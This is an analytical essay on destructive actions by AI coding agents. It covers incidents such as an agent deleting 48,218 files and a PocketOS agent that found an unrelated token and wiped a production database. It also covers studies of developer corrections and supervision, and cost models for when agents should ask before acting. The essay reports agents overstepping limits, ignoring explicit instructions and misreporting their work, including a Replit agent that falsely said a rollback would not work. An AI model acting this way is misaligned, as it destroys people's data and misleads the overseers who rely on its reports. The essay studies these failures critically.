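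An agent may break an instruction because of a software fault, rather than because the model misunderstood the instruction or chose to ignore it. Crane, whose company lost a database in a case described below, collects earlier complaints about the coding tool Cursor. In one from December 2025, a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction but then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team blamed a critical bug in the part of the software that was supposed to let the model plan but not act. If that is correct, the software failed to block commands that the model should have had no way to run. Crane's account of this case is second-hand.

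Another such case comes from OpenAI, which reported that GPT-5.6 Sol acted on three virtual machines other than the ones the user had named. The user had specified the target precisely, but a user who compared the names in the proposed command with those in the request would have seen the difference.

### A command that looked right

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. The agent seems to have tried to follow the developer's instruction, which Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, quotes as "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original".

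The project analysed historical data on stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the developer had divided some repair work into 11 tasks, to carry out on a test copy called the mirror. The first ten went well. The last involved rebuilding the mirror, and Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, explains what went wrong, following the developer's analysis:

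1. The existing script couldn't refresh the mirror in place, so the agent wrote another script to delete the old copy.
2. The mirror contained 614 directory junctions. A junction is a Windows link that looks like an ordinary folder but leads to a folder somewhere else on the disk.
3. The script didn't delete the junctions themselves. It followed them and deleted the files on the other side, which belonged to the working project.

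The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Only 7,332 belonged to the old mirror. The rest, about 87%, belonged to the project the developer had told the agent to leave alone. The script also deleted files from the folder where git keeps its history, so git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents needed to restore them. The developer had no up-to-date copy on another server, and the reports describe no recovery.

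The agent understood the request but misread the disk. Anthropic calls this an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far an action's effects will reach. The only fuller instruction that would have helped is one about junctions, and anyone who thought to write it would already have known about the danger. By the rule above, such an instruction doesn't count as saying more about what the developer wanted.

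A human reader would probably have missed the mistake too. The developer expected a script that deleted the old mirror, and the agent proposed one. Someone who knew how the mirror was built and how the script treated links might have caught the mistake, but many programmers would have run the same script if a chatbot had written it for them. The lack of a human reader contributed less to this incident than to any of the others here.

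The evidence is weaker than the precise numbers make it seem. The developer posted the account on Reddit, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the post has since disappeared. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and the two totals and the final count agree.

Two other 2026 reports, both from Tom's Hardware, describe errors of this kind. *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a user's home directory for a temporary backup and deleted it to undo an earlier mistake. In *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the immediate cause was a variable collision, which happens when a script uses one name for two things. Neither explanation depends on what the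 user meant. A reader might have caught the first error if the command spelled out the home directory's path, but finding a variable collision means checking the code line by line.

### PocketOS and the unrequested deletion

PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database on April 24, 2026. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the company was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing changes before customers see them.

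The agent ran into login details that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk at PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway. To do so it needed a token, a string that works like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, and Crane says the company didn't know it also allowed deleting volumes. The deletion took nine seconds and removed the live data and the backups, because Railway kept the backups on the same volume.

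Crane's newest other backup was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at the rental firms' counters and the firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company eventually recovered the database and that its customer has all the data again.

This is one of the better-documented cases because Railway, which had good reason to dispute Crane's version, confirms its central facts. The agent found a long-lived token on disk and used it to delete the data through Railway's API. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page adds little because it relies on press reports of the same event.

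A fuller instruction might not have changed anything. Crane hasn't published the exact wording of the task, but says nobody asked the agent to delete anything. The agent greatly overreached by looking for someone else's token and using it to destroy a disk, which no reasonable reading of a routine job in staging would include.

PocketOS had also given the agent written rules, which news reports usually say it broke. The rule that the agent later quoted prohibits destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Deleting a volume isn't a git command, but that is a weak defence for wiping a company's database, because the deletion still violated the intent of the rules. Still, the case is less clear than Replit's, where the freeze covered the action directly. Another rule told the agent not to guess, which is sound advice but doesn't prohibit any specific action.

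A person reading the command would probably have stopped it. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, so it wouldn't have been obvious that this was production. But it contained the word "delete", and someone waiting for a routine fix would want to know why the agent was deleting any disk.

### The law professor's missing notes

William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude in early November 2026 to update the page numbers in some old class notes, and went to lunch. According to Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026), Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and the current term's syllabus while he was away. Claude reported the deletion before Baude discovered it and asked whether to try restoring the files from Dropbox. Baude recovered everything that way.

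The request is hard to misread. "Update the page numbers" could leave unclear which notes to update or which edition of the textbook to match, but it can't be read as an instruction to remove the syllabus. The deleted notes had "2023" in their file names, so they may have included the notes Baude wanted updated. If so, the agent found some of the right files but deleted them instead of updating their page numbers.

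The agent may have made temporary copies and deleted the originals by mistake when it cleaned up, or a script that converted the files may have failed halfway. Cross points out that neither the model nor the way it reached the files is public, so the exact point of failure is unclear. For the same reason, nobody can say whether Baude would have noticed the problem in advance. A command that deleted the syllabus by name would have been obvious, but a bug in a conversion script might not have been. Baude has described the loss and the gist of the request first-hand, but hasn't given a record of the commands.

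Nick Davidov, an investor, reported a loss with a similar gap in the evidence. According to Particle.news' *VC Says Anthropic’s Claude Agent Deleted 15 Years of Family Photos*, he allowed Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general desktop work, to remove temporary Office files, and it deleted a folder of family photographs. The agent used terminal commands, so nothing went to the computer's bin, but Davidov restored tens of thousands of items from Apple's iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

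A family photograph isn't a temporary Office file on any reading, so better wording probably wouldn't have saved the folder. Davidov may have approved the agent's description of the job rather than the command itself. Gaubert gave the same sort of approval by accepting the offer to tidy up. If people approve a harmless summary and the agent then runs something broader, they have no chance to notice the mistake when they approve it. This is only a possibility in Davidov's case, because the brief report doesn't establish what appeared on the screen.

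### What an agent's confession can establish

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it hadn't checked, and that it had broken every principle it had been given. Crane treats the reply as a written admission by the party responsible, and much of the press coverage quoted it as one.

But a language model answers "why did you do that?" by producing text that fits the conversation so far. That conversation contained the rules, the commands and their results, and a question from a user who had just lost a database. The model could list what it had done by reading back the commands, but its explanation could sound right without describing what had led to the deletion. An apology that mentions guessing and failing to check fits nearly any accident. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent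 “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises caution about the details because some of them come from the chatbot.

The Replit case gives a direct reason to distrust an agent's account of its own actions. The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that a rollback wouldn't work. Lemkin could check the claim about the rollback, and it was wrong. If he had believed it, the data might have stayed lost unnecessarily. Nobody can check the claim about panic in the same way, and the agent's false claim about the rollback gives no reason to accept it. Lemkin later told Fortune that the right response next time would be to challenge such statements.

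Confessions are still useful as reports of damage. Claude told Baude which files it had deleted, and Baude could check the folder to confirm they were gone. But Claude's statement that it had deleted them through its "own carelessness", quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*, gave no mechanism that would help prevent another case. The developer who lost 48,218 files had much better evidence in the script and its log, which make it possible to trace how the deletion reached the wrong folder.

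Anthropic built the same caution into auto mode. Its classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might produce a persuasive justification, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. I see no obvious reason to trust such explanations more after the damage than before it. Text that a model produced before acting would be somewhat better evidence, because the model wasn't yet responding to an accusation, but it may still be incomplete.

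How PocketOS is classified depends partly on the agent's confession, which is the main source for the idea that it confused staging with production. If the agent did confuse them, it misread its environment as well as overreaching. Otherwise, it may never have considered where the volume was used. The rest of the case, including the token and the missing confirmation step, doesn't depend on the confession.

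### Access, backups and the size of the loss

Many people who read about these incidents draw the simpler lesson that the agents had too much access and the victims had poor backups. Crane blames Railway more than the agent. A token created for web addresses could delete a production disk, the interface required no confirmation, and the backups were on the same disk as the data. Reddit users similarly advised the developer with the junctions to keep a copy elsewhere. On this view, the wording of a request hardly matters, because any mistake would have been a disaster.

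Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume. In the forum post *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer describes removing one of two conflicting volumes through the same interface. The post mentions no agent. In a duplicate thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee confirms that such deletions were immediate and permanent, whereas deletions made through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours. A person could therefore suffer the same loss without an AI system misreading anything, as happened at GitLab in 2017.

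The PocketOS loss began with a deletion that nobody had asked the agent to make. A commenter on Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) argues that keeping backups on the same disk was risky, but that the loss happened because the agent acted without being told to. This is the usual reply, that access determines how large a loss can be but a mistake is still needed to cause one. It seems right, and it supports assigning the agent some of the blame, but it doesn't show that the agent misread an instruction.

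The two explanations also combine. The expected damage per request is *m*(1 − *c*), the share of requests misread and not corrected in time, multiplied by the average damage from such a misreading. In the earlier invented example, 5 misreadings in 10,000 requests took effect in chat and 250 with an agent. Suppose each one takes four hours to repair without backups and fifteen minutes with them.

| Hours lost per 10,000 requests | Chat | Agent |
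|---|---|---|
| Without backups | 20 | 1,000 |
| With backups | 1.25 | 62.5 |

Good backups cut the agent's cost by a factor of sixteen and take less work than reading every command. Yet the agent with backups still costs about three times as much as chat did without them. Readers matter as well as backups, because the cost differs fifty-fold between the chat and agent columns.

Limiting an agent's access can prevent a loss as well as reduce it. If the PocketOS agent hadn't been able to find a powerful token, its attempt would have failed and Crane would have seen an error message. For tasks that never require deletion, removing the ability to delete may be the better protection, because it works no matter what the agent misunderstands.

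Limiting an agent's permissions works less well when the task requires the dangerous ability. Gaubert wanted the agent to delete a worktree, and an agent that can delete one worktree can usually delete others. Cross recommends giving an agent write access only to the files a task needs. That might have protected Baude's syllabus, but not the old notes if those were the files to be updated. In such cases permission settings can't separate the right deletion from the wrong one, so the agent has to understand what the person wants.

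The rival explanation, which blames broad access, also doesn't account for why that access became dangerous when it did. Users had often held the same permissions for years, but they read a chatbot's suggestions before acting on them. Giving those permissions to an agent can remove that reading step, so a company that blames the access and one that blames the missing reader may be describing the same decision.

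### Which cases fit the argument

The answers below take each account at face value, except for the agents' explanations of their own motives.

| Incident | Would a fuller request have prevented it? | Would the user have seen it in the proposed action? | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mergify's worktrees | Very probably | Yes, but approved it unread | Uncommitted work lost |
| Anthropic's remote branches | Yes, if the user meant local ones | Yes | Not stated |
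| Anthropic's "cancel my job" | Yes | Yes | Attempt only |
| Railway connection error | Perhaps | Yes | Unclear |
| Replit's code freeze | No | Yes | Data recovered |
| 48,218 files on Windows | No | Probably not | No recovery reported |
| PocketOS | Probably not | Probably | Data recovered |
| Baude's notes | Probably not | Unknown | Files recovered |
| Davidov's photographs | Probably not | Unknown | Files recovered |

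The evidence for the argument is strongest for requests that leave the scope open. Gaubert's exchange is the best case because the account includes what each side wrote, what Gaubert meant and the command that followed. Anthropic's branch deletion is similar, but the account is less detailed. The "cancel my job" entry provides some evidence for requests with a missing target, though no loss is known, and the Railway customer's post provides some for requests with an unclear operation. These four short accounts show that misread requests can lead to destructive actions outside a laboratory, but they are far too few to estimate how often this happens.

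Most of the best-known destructive incidents did not come from misread instructions. Replit's agent had a clear order, the PocketOS agent deleted something nobody had mentioned, and the agent on Windows was wrong about the disk. These three cases are poor evidence that people should write clearer instructions. The Replit case, and probably the PocketOS one, supports the broader claim that someone should see a destructive command before it runs, but that person would only have needed to refuse the command, not interpret an ambiguous instruction.

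News coverage may explain part of this pattern. A lost production database affects customers and makes the news, whereas a programmer who loses an afternoon's work because an agent misunderstood "old" will usually just redo it. Gaubert's case is public because Gaubert wrote a blog post about it, and the branch deletion is public because Anthropic published parts of a log it keeps. Ordinary misreadings could be much more common than the famous accidents and still leave little public record.

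## How people correct agents after the action has been taken

Agents often act on a misreading before anyone can correct it, but developers still correct them constantly afterward. Most of the mistakes developers point out do little harm beyond wasting their time.

### What developers objected to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 sessions in which developers used coding agents on 1,639 projects. Most of the logs come from SpecStory, a tool that saves agent conversations as files, which some developers publish along with their code. The rest come from an early release of SWE-chat, a dataset discussed below. The logs date from September 2024 to April 2026.

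The researchers counted an episode only if the developer objected to something the agent had done. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because a complaint may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It proposed 29,896 episodes and, in a second pass, discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. It often discarded episodes because the developer hadn't complained or because the agent might have done the work outside the log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and accepted 93%. Reviewers also rated how completely the method had found the valid episodes in 30 sessions, giving it an average of 1.77 out of 2.

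GPT-5.4 then labelled each episode, sometimes with several kinds of failure at once:

| Kind of failure | All | In an editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a limit the developer had stated | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
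| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Overreached | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

In one misreading, a developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loads more items as the user scrolls. The developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. Tang and colleagues trace 44.10% of the episodes where agents misread intent to an underspecified instruction like this one. Those cases make up about 12% of all episodes. By contrast, they attribute nearly three-quarters of the cases where agents broke a limit to agents failing to follow an instruction they had clearly received.

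These are shares of complaints, and people complain about some mistakes more than others. A developer who has said "don't touch the database" will probably protest when the agent touches it, but may fix a small coding error without complaining. As in chat logs, misreadings that nobody noticed are missing. The labels for causes are also fairly rough, matching the researchers' own on 72 of 100 hand-checked episodes. Misread requests could therefore make up more or less than 12% of agents' mistakes.

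Agents that overreached had often also misread the request. When one developer asked why a slide was in landscape format, the agent took this as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides. The developer had wanted the whole presentation in landscape. Among episodes with a visible resolution, developers took over the work themselves in 13.33% of those involving overreach, a higher rate than for any other kind of problem. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to put back. A developer who undoes the change may never explain what the original request meant.

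### What the mistakes cost

In 90.50% of episodes, the developer lost only effort or some trust in the agent. Another 8.44% involved damage that was easy to reverse, such as code that no longer ran. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, involved damage that was hard to reverse.

The 0.07% figure is uncertain, partly because severity was the least reliable label. In the 100 episodes the researchers checked by hand, GPT-5.4's severity label matched theirs in only 64. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. Such damage was rare under both models' labels, but 2% of the full set would be over 300 episodes. Session logs also omit any loss the developer discovers after the session ends.

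Of the 11 severe cases, five affected systems outside the project and four affected the project as a whole, for example its release or recorded history. In most of the 11, as in many well-known incidents, the agent went beyond what the developer had explicitly authorised, so clarifying an ambiguous request would not have prevented those cases.

One of the 11 shows how little a late correction can achieve. A developer wanted users to be able to log in without passwords. The agent's changes to the company's cloud settings replaced the store of user accounts, and the developer reported that existing users' data was gone. It was too late to save the data, and the agent's next changes would have deleted the store again. The developer finally told it to stop making changes and only plan a recovery.

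Only 9.33% of episodes have a resolution visible in the conversation. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. That last figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because an episode entered the data only if the developer objected, so mistakes that agents caught first are mostly missing. The other 90.67% of episodes aren't necessarily failures, since people seldom write back to confirm that a fix worked.

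### Editors and the command line

Some coding agents work inside a code editor, where the developer sees changes next to the rest of the code. Others run from the command line, a text window for typing commands, and tend to take on broader jobs.

Damage was about equally common in the two settings, at 8.98% of complaints in editors and 7.67% on the command line, but command-line damage more often extended beyond the code or the task in hand. Only 58.85% of it was limited to the code or task, compared with 83.67% in editors. Command-line agents more often affected the wider project, for instance by putting the wrong page on a live website (31.03% of damage, against 12.70% in editors), and outside systems (7.82% against 1.60%). Per 1,000 complaints, there were about 32 cases of this wider damage on the command line and 15 in editors.

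Command-line users also complained less, with 0.051 episodes per message compared with 0.132 for editor users. Their agents may have made fewer mistakes, or the users may not have been watching closely enough to notice them, and the logs don't show which. Tang and colleagues add that the groups used different agents for different tasks, so the way of working may not have caused the differences. The patterns held when they compared only SpecStory sessions, which removes one possible explanation.

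### How often people step in, and why

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collects sessions from developers who install a logging tool called Entire and publish the results. By September 2026, it included almost 18,000 sessions with more than 229,000 user messages. In the Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back against the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted the agent in 4.5%.

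Tang and colleagues quote the older figures from the first release in April, which were 41% and 5%. The dataset has since grown from 205 repositories to 707, so the difference may come from new participants rather than a change in how people treat agents. Some of the April sessions are also in Tang and colleagues' data, so the two studies are not independent.

The 45.7% rate is well above the share of corrections in chat logs, where nearly a quarter of messages repaired or reworded a request, but pushback here includes reports that the code doesn't work, which may have nothing to do with a misunderstanding. Tang and colleagues' rate for command-line sessions is about nine times lower, partly because they count a whole disagreement as one episode and discard weakly supported episodes. Neither rate is an estimate of *m*, the share of requests misread.

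Interruptions can still catch a misreading early. One developer asked for an update to a README file, the short introduction to a project, and the agent began running installation commands. The developer stopped it and repeated the request word for word. People also interrupted agents that had finished a plan and were about to carry it out. The step from planning to execution came last in 14.7% of interrupted turns, though it makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. These users seem to have read the plan and redirected the agent before it changed any code, much as they would have in chat.

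Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reason, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Developers also stepped in because it chose a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

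Developers therefore spend much of their supervision explaining what they meant. One wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions". The figure for risky commands may be lower because misunderstandings are more common, so it doesn't show that people care less about such commands. But 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. These people check the agent's code more carefully than its pending actions, although a command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code.

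The same need to explain arises outside programming. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) had 20 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent that used websites for them. Participants could pause the agent or take over at any point, and they did so to fix errors, get past awkward web pages and state preferences they had left out.

When asking for toothpaste, for example, participants often didn't mention a brand until they saw the agent going against their preference. Someone watching can name the brand before the agent places an order, but someone who comes back an hour later may have to return the toothpaste. Some participants stopped the agent early to prevent mistakes they couldn't undo.

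Guo and colleagues sorted participants by how often and when they intervened, how much of the task they did themselves, and whether they handed control back to the agent. One group rarely intervened, while another usually waited until late in the task and then finished it themselves. An average intervention rate can therefore hide the fact that some people give the agent almost no guidance once it has started.

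### Correction before and after the effect

Late corrections work well in programming because developers can usually discard an agent's edit before it affects anyone else. The edit changes a file immediately, but colleagues and customers are usually unaffected until the developer commits and shares it.

People can still reject an agent's work after it is done, at least when the work is code, and developers often do. Baumann and colleagues found that 59.4% of the code lines agents produced ended up in the developers' commits. Developers deleted 29.8%, and most of the rest had been overwritten by the agents themselves or by the developer. In a check of 100 deletions, 92 of the deleted pieces did not reappear in any form. Some of these deletions followed a complaint, but others may have left no message, and Tang and colleagues would have missed those.

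For a late correction to prevent lasting harm, someone must notice the mistake and be able to undo it. Suppose an agent misreads a share *m* of requests, and a share *c* of those misreadings are corrected before they take effect. Of the rest, someone notices a share *n* in time, and a share *u* of those noticed can be fully undone. The share of requests that end in a lasting misreading is then *m*(1 − *c*)(1 − *nu*).

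In the earlier invented example, an agent carried out 250 misreadings in 10,000 requests. The table shows how many would last under different assumptions, which are also invented:

| Noticed (*n*) | Noticed and can be undone (*u*) | Lasting misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 98% | About 30 |
| 40% | 98% | 152 |
| 90% | 50% | About 138 |

To correct an agent's misreading of an instruction after it has acted, people generally need to notice the mistake and be able to reverse the action. Even when they can do both, undoing the mistake takes time.

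Sending an email is a common example of an action that can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own machine, for five everyday tasks. In one, the agent wrote and sent an email asking a professor for clarification. The students' trust fell most on this task, to an average of 3.10 out of 5, and their wish for the agent to ask first was strongest, at 4.65. Choosing which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes but didn't provoke the same reaction, perhaps because students could check the answer.

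Students sometimes regretted an action because they hadn't authorised it, even when they rated the output as successful. Once the agent has emailed the professor, the only way to correct the action is to send the professor a second email. The study was small, and it used a test email account, so students might have objected more strongly if the messages had been real.

Mistakes can also be hard to notice. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks and an agent that sometimes produced a deliberate defect. When a defect made an automatic check fail, participants readily found it. When the checks passed despite the defect, participants fixed it in only 28 of 71 tasks, although they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution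 at 4 or 5 out of 5.

These defects violated written requirements, so the result doesn't directly measure how often people notice that an agent has misunderstood their request. The person who wrote a vague request at least knows what they meant, but they have little reason to check if the agent's report only repeats their words.

People may be least likely to notice the failures that worry them most. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used 163,487 Reddit posts to identify 23 ways in which agents disappoint the people who delegate to them, then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. The more serious these users considered a type of failure, the less noticeable they expected it to be (a correlation of −0.61). Taking a consequential action without asking was one type they rated as both serious and hard to notice. These ratings are expectations, and only 14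 to 17 people rated each type. People also can't report failures they never noticed, which could make the failures they do report seem easier to spot than they are.

### Learning from frequent, cheap failures

Under gradual deployment, a company releases an AI system in stages, learns from what goes wrong, and then allows the system to do more. Results from coding agents can seem encouraging for this approach because failures are common enough to study, usually minor, and visible enough that users complain.

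Researchers at Meta put this into practice in *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026). They began with coding sessions that engineers had marked "dislike" and sorted the problems into categories such as ignoring instructions, making unrequested changes and repeating the same step. Automatic classifiers then found these kinds of misbehaviour in about 29% of some 42,900 sessions. The researchers could therefore use categories drawn from complaints to find cases that nobody had reported.

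They next built an observer that checks an agent's work at intervals and inserts a correction when it finds one of these problems. About 91% of sessions that needed a single correction recovered, meaning that the agent stopped misbehaving in that way over its next 15 steps and made progress. An agent that had already deleted a file could count as recovered even if the file was still gone. In a 15-day experiment with half the traffic in each group, engineers also had to intervene less often when the observer was on.

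Individual users learn as well. One of Mittal and colleagues' participants discarded an agent's unrequested changes and redid a small fix by hand, then began stating limits explicitly and reading the changes before committing them instead of trusting the agent's summary. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects in the first half and 51.4% in the second, after seeing which of their earlier solutions had failed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks.

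Tang and colleagues propose running their analysis continuously on live sessions to supply test cases and suggest improvements. Mittal and colleagues want tools that let people flag unexpected behaviour as it happens. Complaints per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have improved through this kind of feedback, but changes in which agents people used and how they worked could also explain the fall.

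Agents don't always carry corrections over from one session to the next. If one session on a project contained a complaint, the next contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% when the earlier session had none. Some projects are probably just harder, but lost corrections may also contribute. While complaints fell overall, a growing share were about agents breaking developers' limits or making false reports. Tang and colleagues suspect that training rewards working code more reliably than obedience to a developer's limits, which is harder to measure.

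### Supervision behind the low damage rate

Tang and colleagues also suggest that their damage figures may be low because developers catch agents' mistakes before they spread and do lasting harm. If so, the 0.07% reflects the work of agents and attentive people together, and would rise as people hand over longer tasks and stop watching. The researchers doubt that continuous review can keep up with agents working in the background, and see the damage that command-line agents do beyond the code as an early warning.

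Baumann and colleagues report that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted or pushed back in roughly half. They conclude that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they are learning when to seek guidance, which leaves people to provide guidance the agents didn't ask for.

People become less attentive as they go on. When Anthropic slipped a dangerous command into coding sessions, paid testers blocked it about 17% of the time early on, but only about 5% of the time after answering 50 or more prompts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when a visible failure had come just before, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group is tiny, but the result suggests that the alertness a mistake produces may not last long.

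Better agents could make this worse. Wu and colleagues cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the less often an automatic system fails, the less practice people get at catching the failures that remain. A developer who corrects an agent twice a year, rather than ten times a day, may not stay familiar with how it goes wrong.

However, experienced users may be supervising agents differently, not just less. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often when something looks wrong. In SWE-chat, the rate of interruptions has stayed steady over time.

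In SWE-chat, the median Claude Code turn lasts about 20 seconds, and nine in ten end within a minute and a half, so a developer can often see a mistake almost as soon as it happens. These short turns weaken the claim that supervision has already collapsed. But they also mean the low damage rate comes mostly from work that people could check within minutes, so it is poor evidence of how much damage an agent would do if left alone overnight.

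We can't tell from complaint logs alone how much of the safety comes from the people watching the agent. If nobody is watching when an agent deletes the wrong data, no one complains, and the log looks the same as if nothing had gone wrong. A better test would compare tasks by how long the agent worked before anyone checked on it, and measure damage by inspecting the files and systems afterwards.

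Until someone runs that test, the argument for learning from failures is strongest where people notice mistakes and can undo them, as with edits to code that git has recorded. A company could reasonably give agents more freedom there first. It has much less reason to give them the same freedom to send emails, spend money or change a live database, because even many harmless coding errors are little evidence of how people would recover from a mistake they couldn't reverse.

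## Questions, plans and automatic checks in place of the reader

A person reading a chatbot's answer could notice that the chatbot had misunderstood them, refuse to use the answer, and explain what they had meant. Developers have built several substitutes for that person. An agent can ask a question or present a plan before it acts. The harness can request permission, pass the decision to a second model, block certain commands, or save a copy to restore later. Most of these replace only part of what the reader did, and those that interrupt the user have to be useful enough to justify it.

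### When a question is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a person's email and offered to put meetings in their calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the person wanted to schedule something, then compared the expected value of opening the calendar, asking first and doing nothing. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was intermediate and opened the calendar when it was high. The cut-offs depended on the value of each outcome, including the annoyance of a needless question.

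Someone who has given an agent an order rarely wants it to do nothing, so the agent must choose between acting and asking. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best reading is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, and *c* the loss from asking (not, here, the share of misreadings corrected). Acting on the best reading loses *p* × *L* on average. Asking loses *c* whatever the answer, but removes the risk if the question settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*.

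Suppose *p*, the chance of a misreading, is 0.2 and a question takes the user one minute to answer. If the agent might give a function the wrong name, which takes two minutes to fix, the expected loss is 0.4 minutes and it should guess. If it might delete work that took 2,000 minutes to produce, the expected loss is 400 minutes and it should ask. In the second case, asking saves time on average whenever *p* is above 1 in 2,000.

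In chat, a misreading that the reader notices takes about one more message to fix, and asking a question also takes about one. When *L* equals *c*, guessing takes less time on average than asking, however vague the request, because *p* is less than 1. But if readers miss one misreading in ten, and each of those wastes an hour instead of a minute, the average loss rises to 6.9 minutes, and a question is worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 14%. Guessing was therefore sensible for most chat requests, but it becomes a bad habit when the same model can delete things. The agents that Ji and colleagues tested acted almost as readily when an instruction mentioned a production system as when it didn't, which suggests that *L* had little effect on their decisions.

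Asking can also take longer. If the user has gone to lunch and the agent must wait an hour, *c* is 60 minutes and a question is worth the delay only if *L* exceeds 300 minutes, as it still does for deleted work.

Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the goal is uncertain. If LookOut couldn't identify the day an email referred to, it displayed the whole week. An agent told to clean up old branches might estimate a 60% chance that the programmer means both the laptop and the server, and a 40% chance that they mean only the laptop. If a wrong deletion on the server would lose 2,000 minutes, deleting in both places has an expected loss of 800 minutes. Deleting only the laptop's copies and saying so is correct on either reading, though possibly incomplete, and would at worst require a one-minute follow-up. On these figures, it is better than asking.

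### What a good answer is worth

A clarifying question lets the user correct a misreading before it has any effect. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, estimated how much agents that operate a desktop computer could gain from better information. They rewrote the instructions in the OSWorld benchmark to spell out what its scoring program would accept. In other runs, a simulated user responded to failed attempts, and the agent could retry up to five times. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded.

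| Model | Original instruction | Clarified beforehand | Retries, told only that it failed | Retries, told what was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.576 | 0.681 | 0.645 | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 | 0.731 | 0.732 | 0.774 |
| Kimi 2.5 | 0.508 | 0.555 | 0.623 | 0.727 |

The last two columns are close to a direct comparison of veto and repair. Specifying what was wrong, rather than only that something was wrong, raised success by 4 to 10 percentage points.

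It also did better than clarifying the instruction beforehand. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that some ambiguities appear only during execution. For example, "Delete login-v1" seems clear until git reports that the branch contains unmerged work. Part of the gain must come from the extra attempts, since Kimi improved more from uninformative retries than from a clearer instruction. Retries also require a task that the agent can safely get wrong the first time.

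None of these agents had to ask for clarification. The researchers took the clarifications from the scoring program, so the results show how much a good answer helps, but not whether an agent would have asked the right question.

The answer also has to arrive in time. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from an instruction and supplied it partway through the run. On one benchmark, when the missing information was about the goal, agents solved 40% of tasks at least once in three attempts if they never received it, and 80% if they had it from the start. Supplying it 10% of the way through the run gave 78%, but supplying it 30% of the way through gave only 50%. Information about which data to use lost its value more gradually, though the results for each type of information come from at most 28 combinations of task and model.

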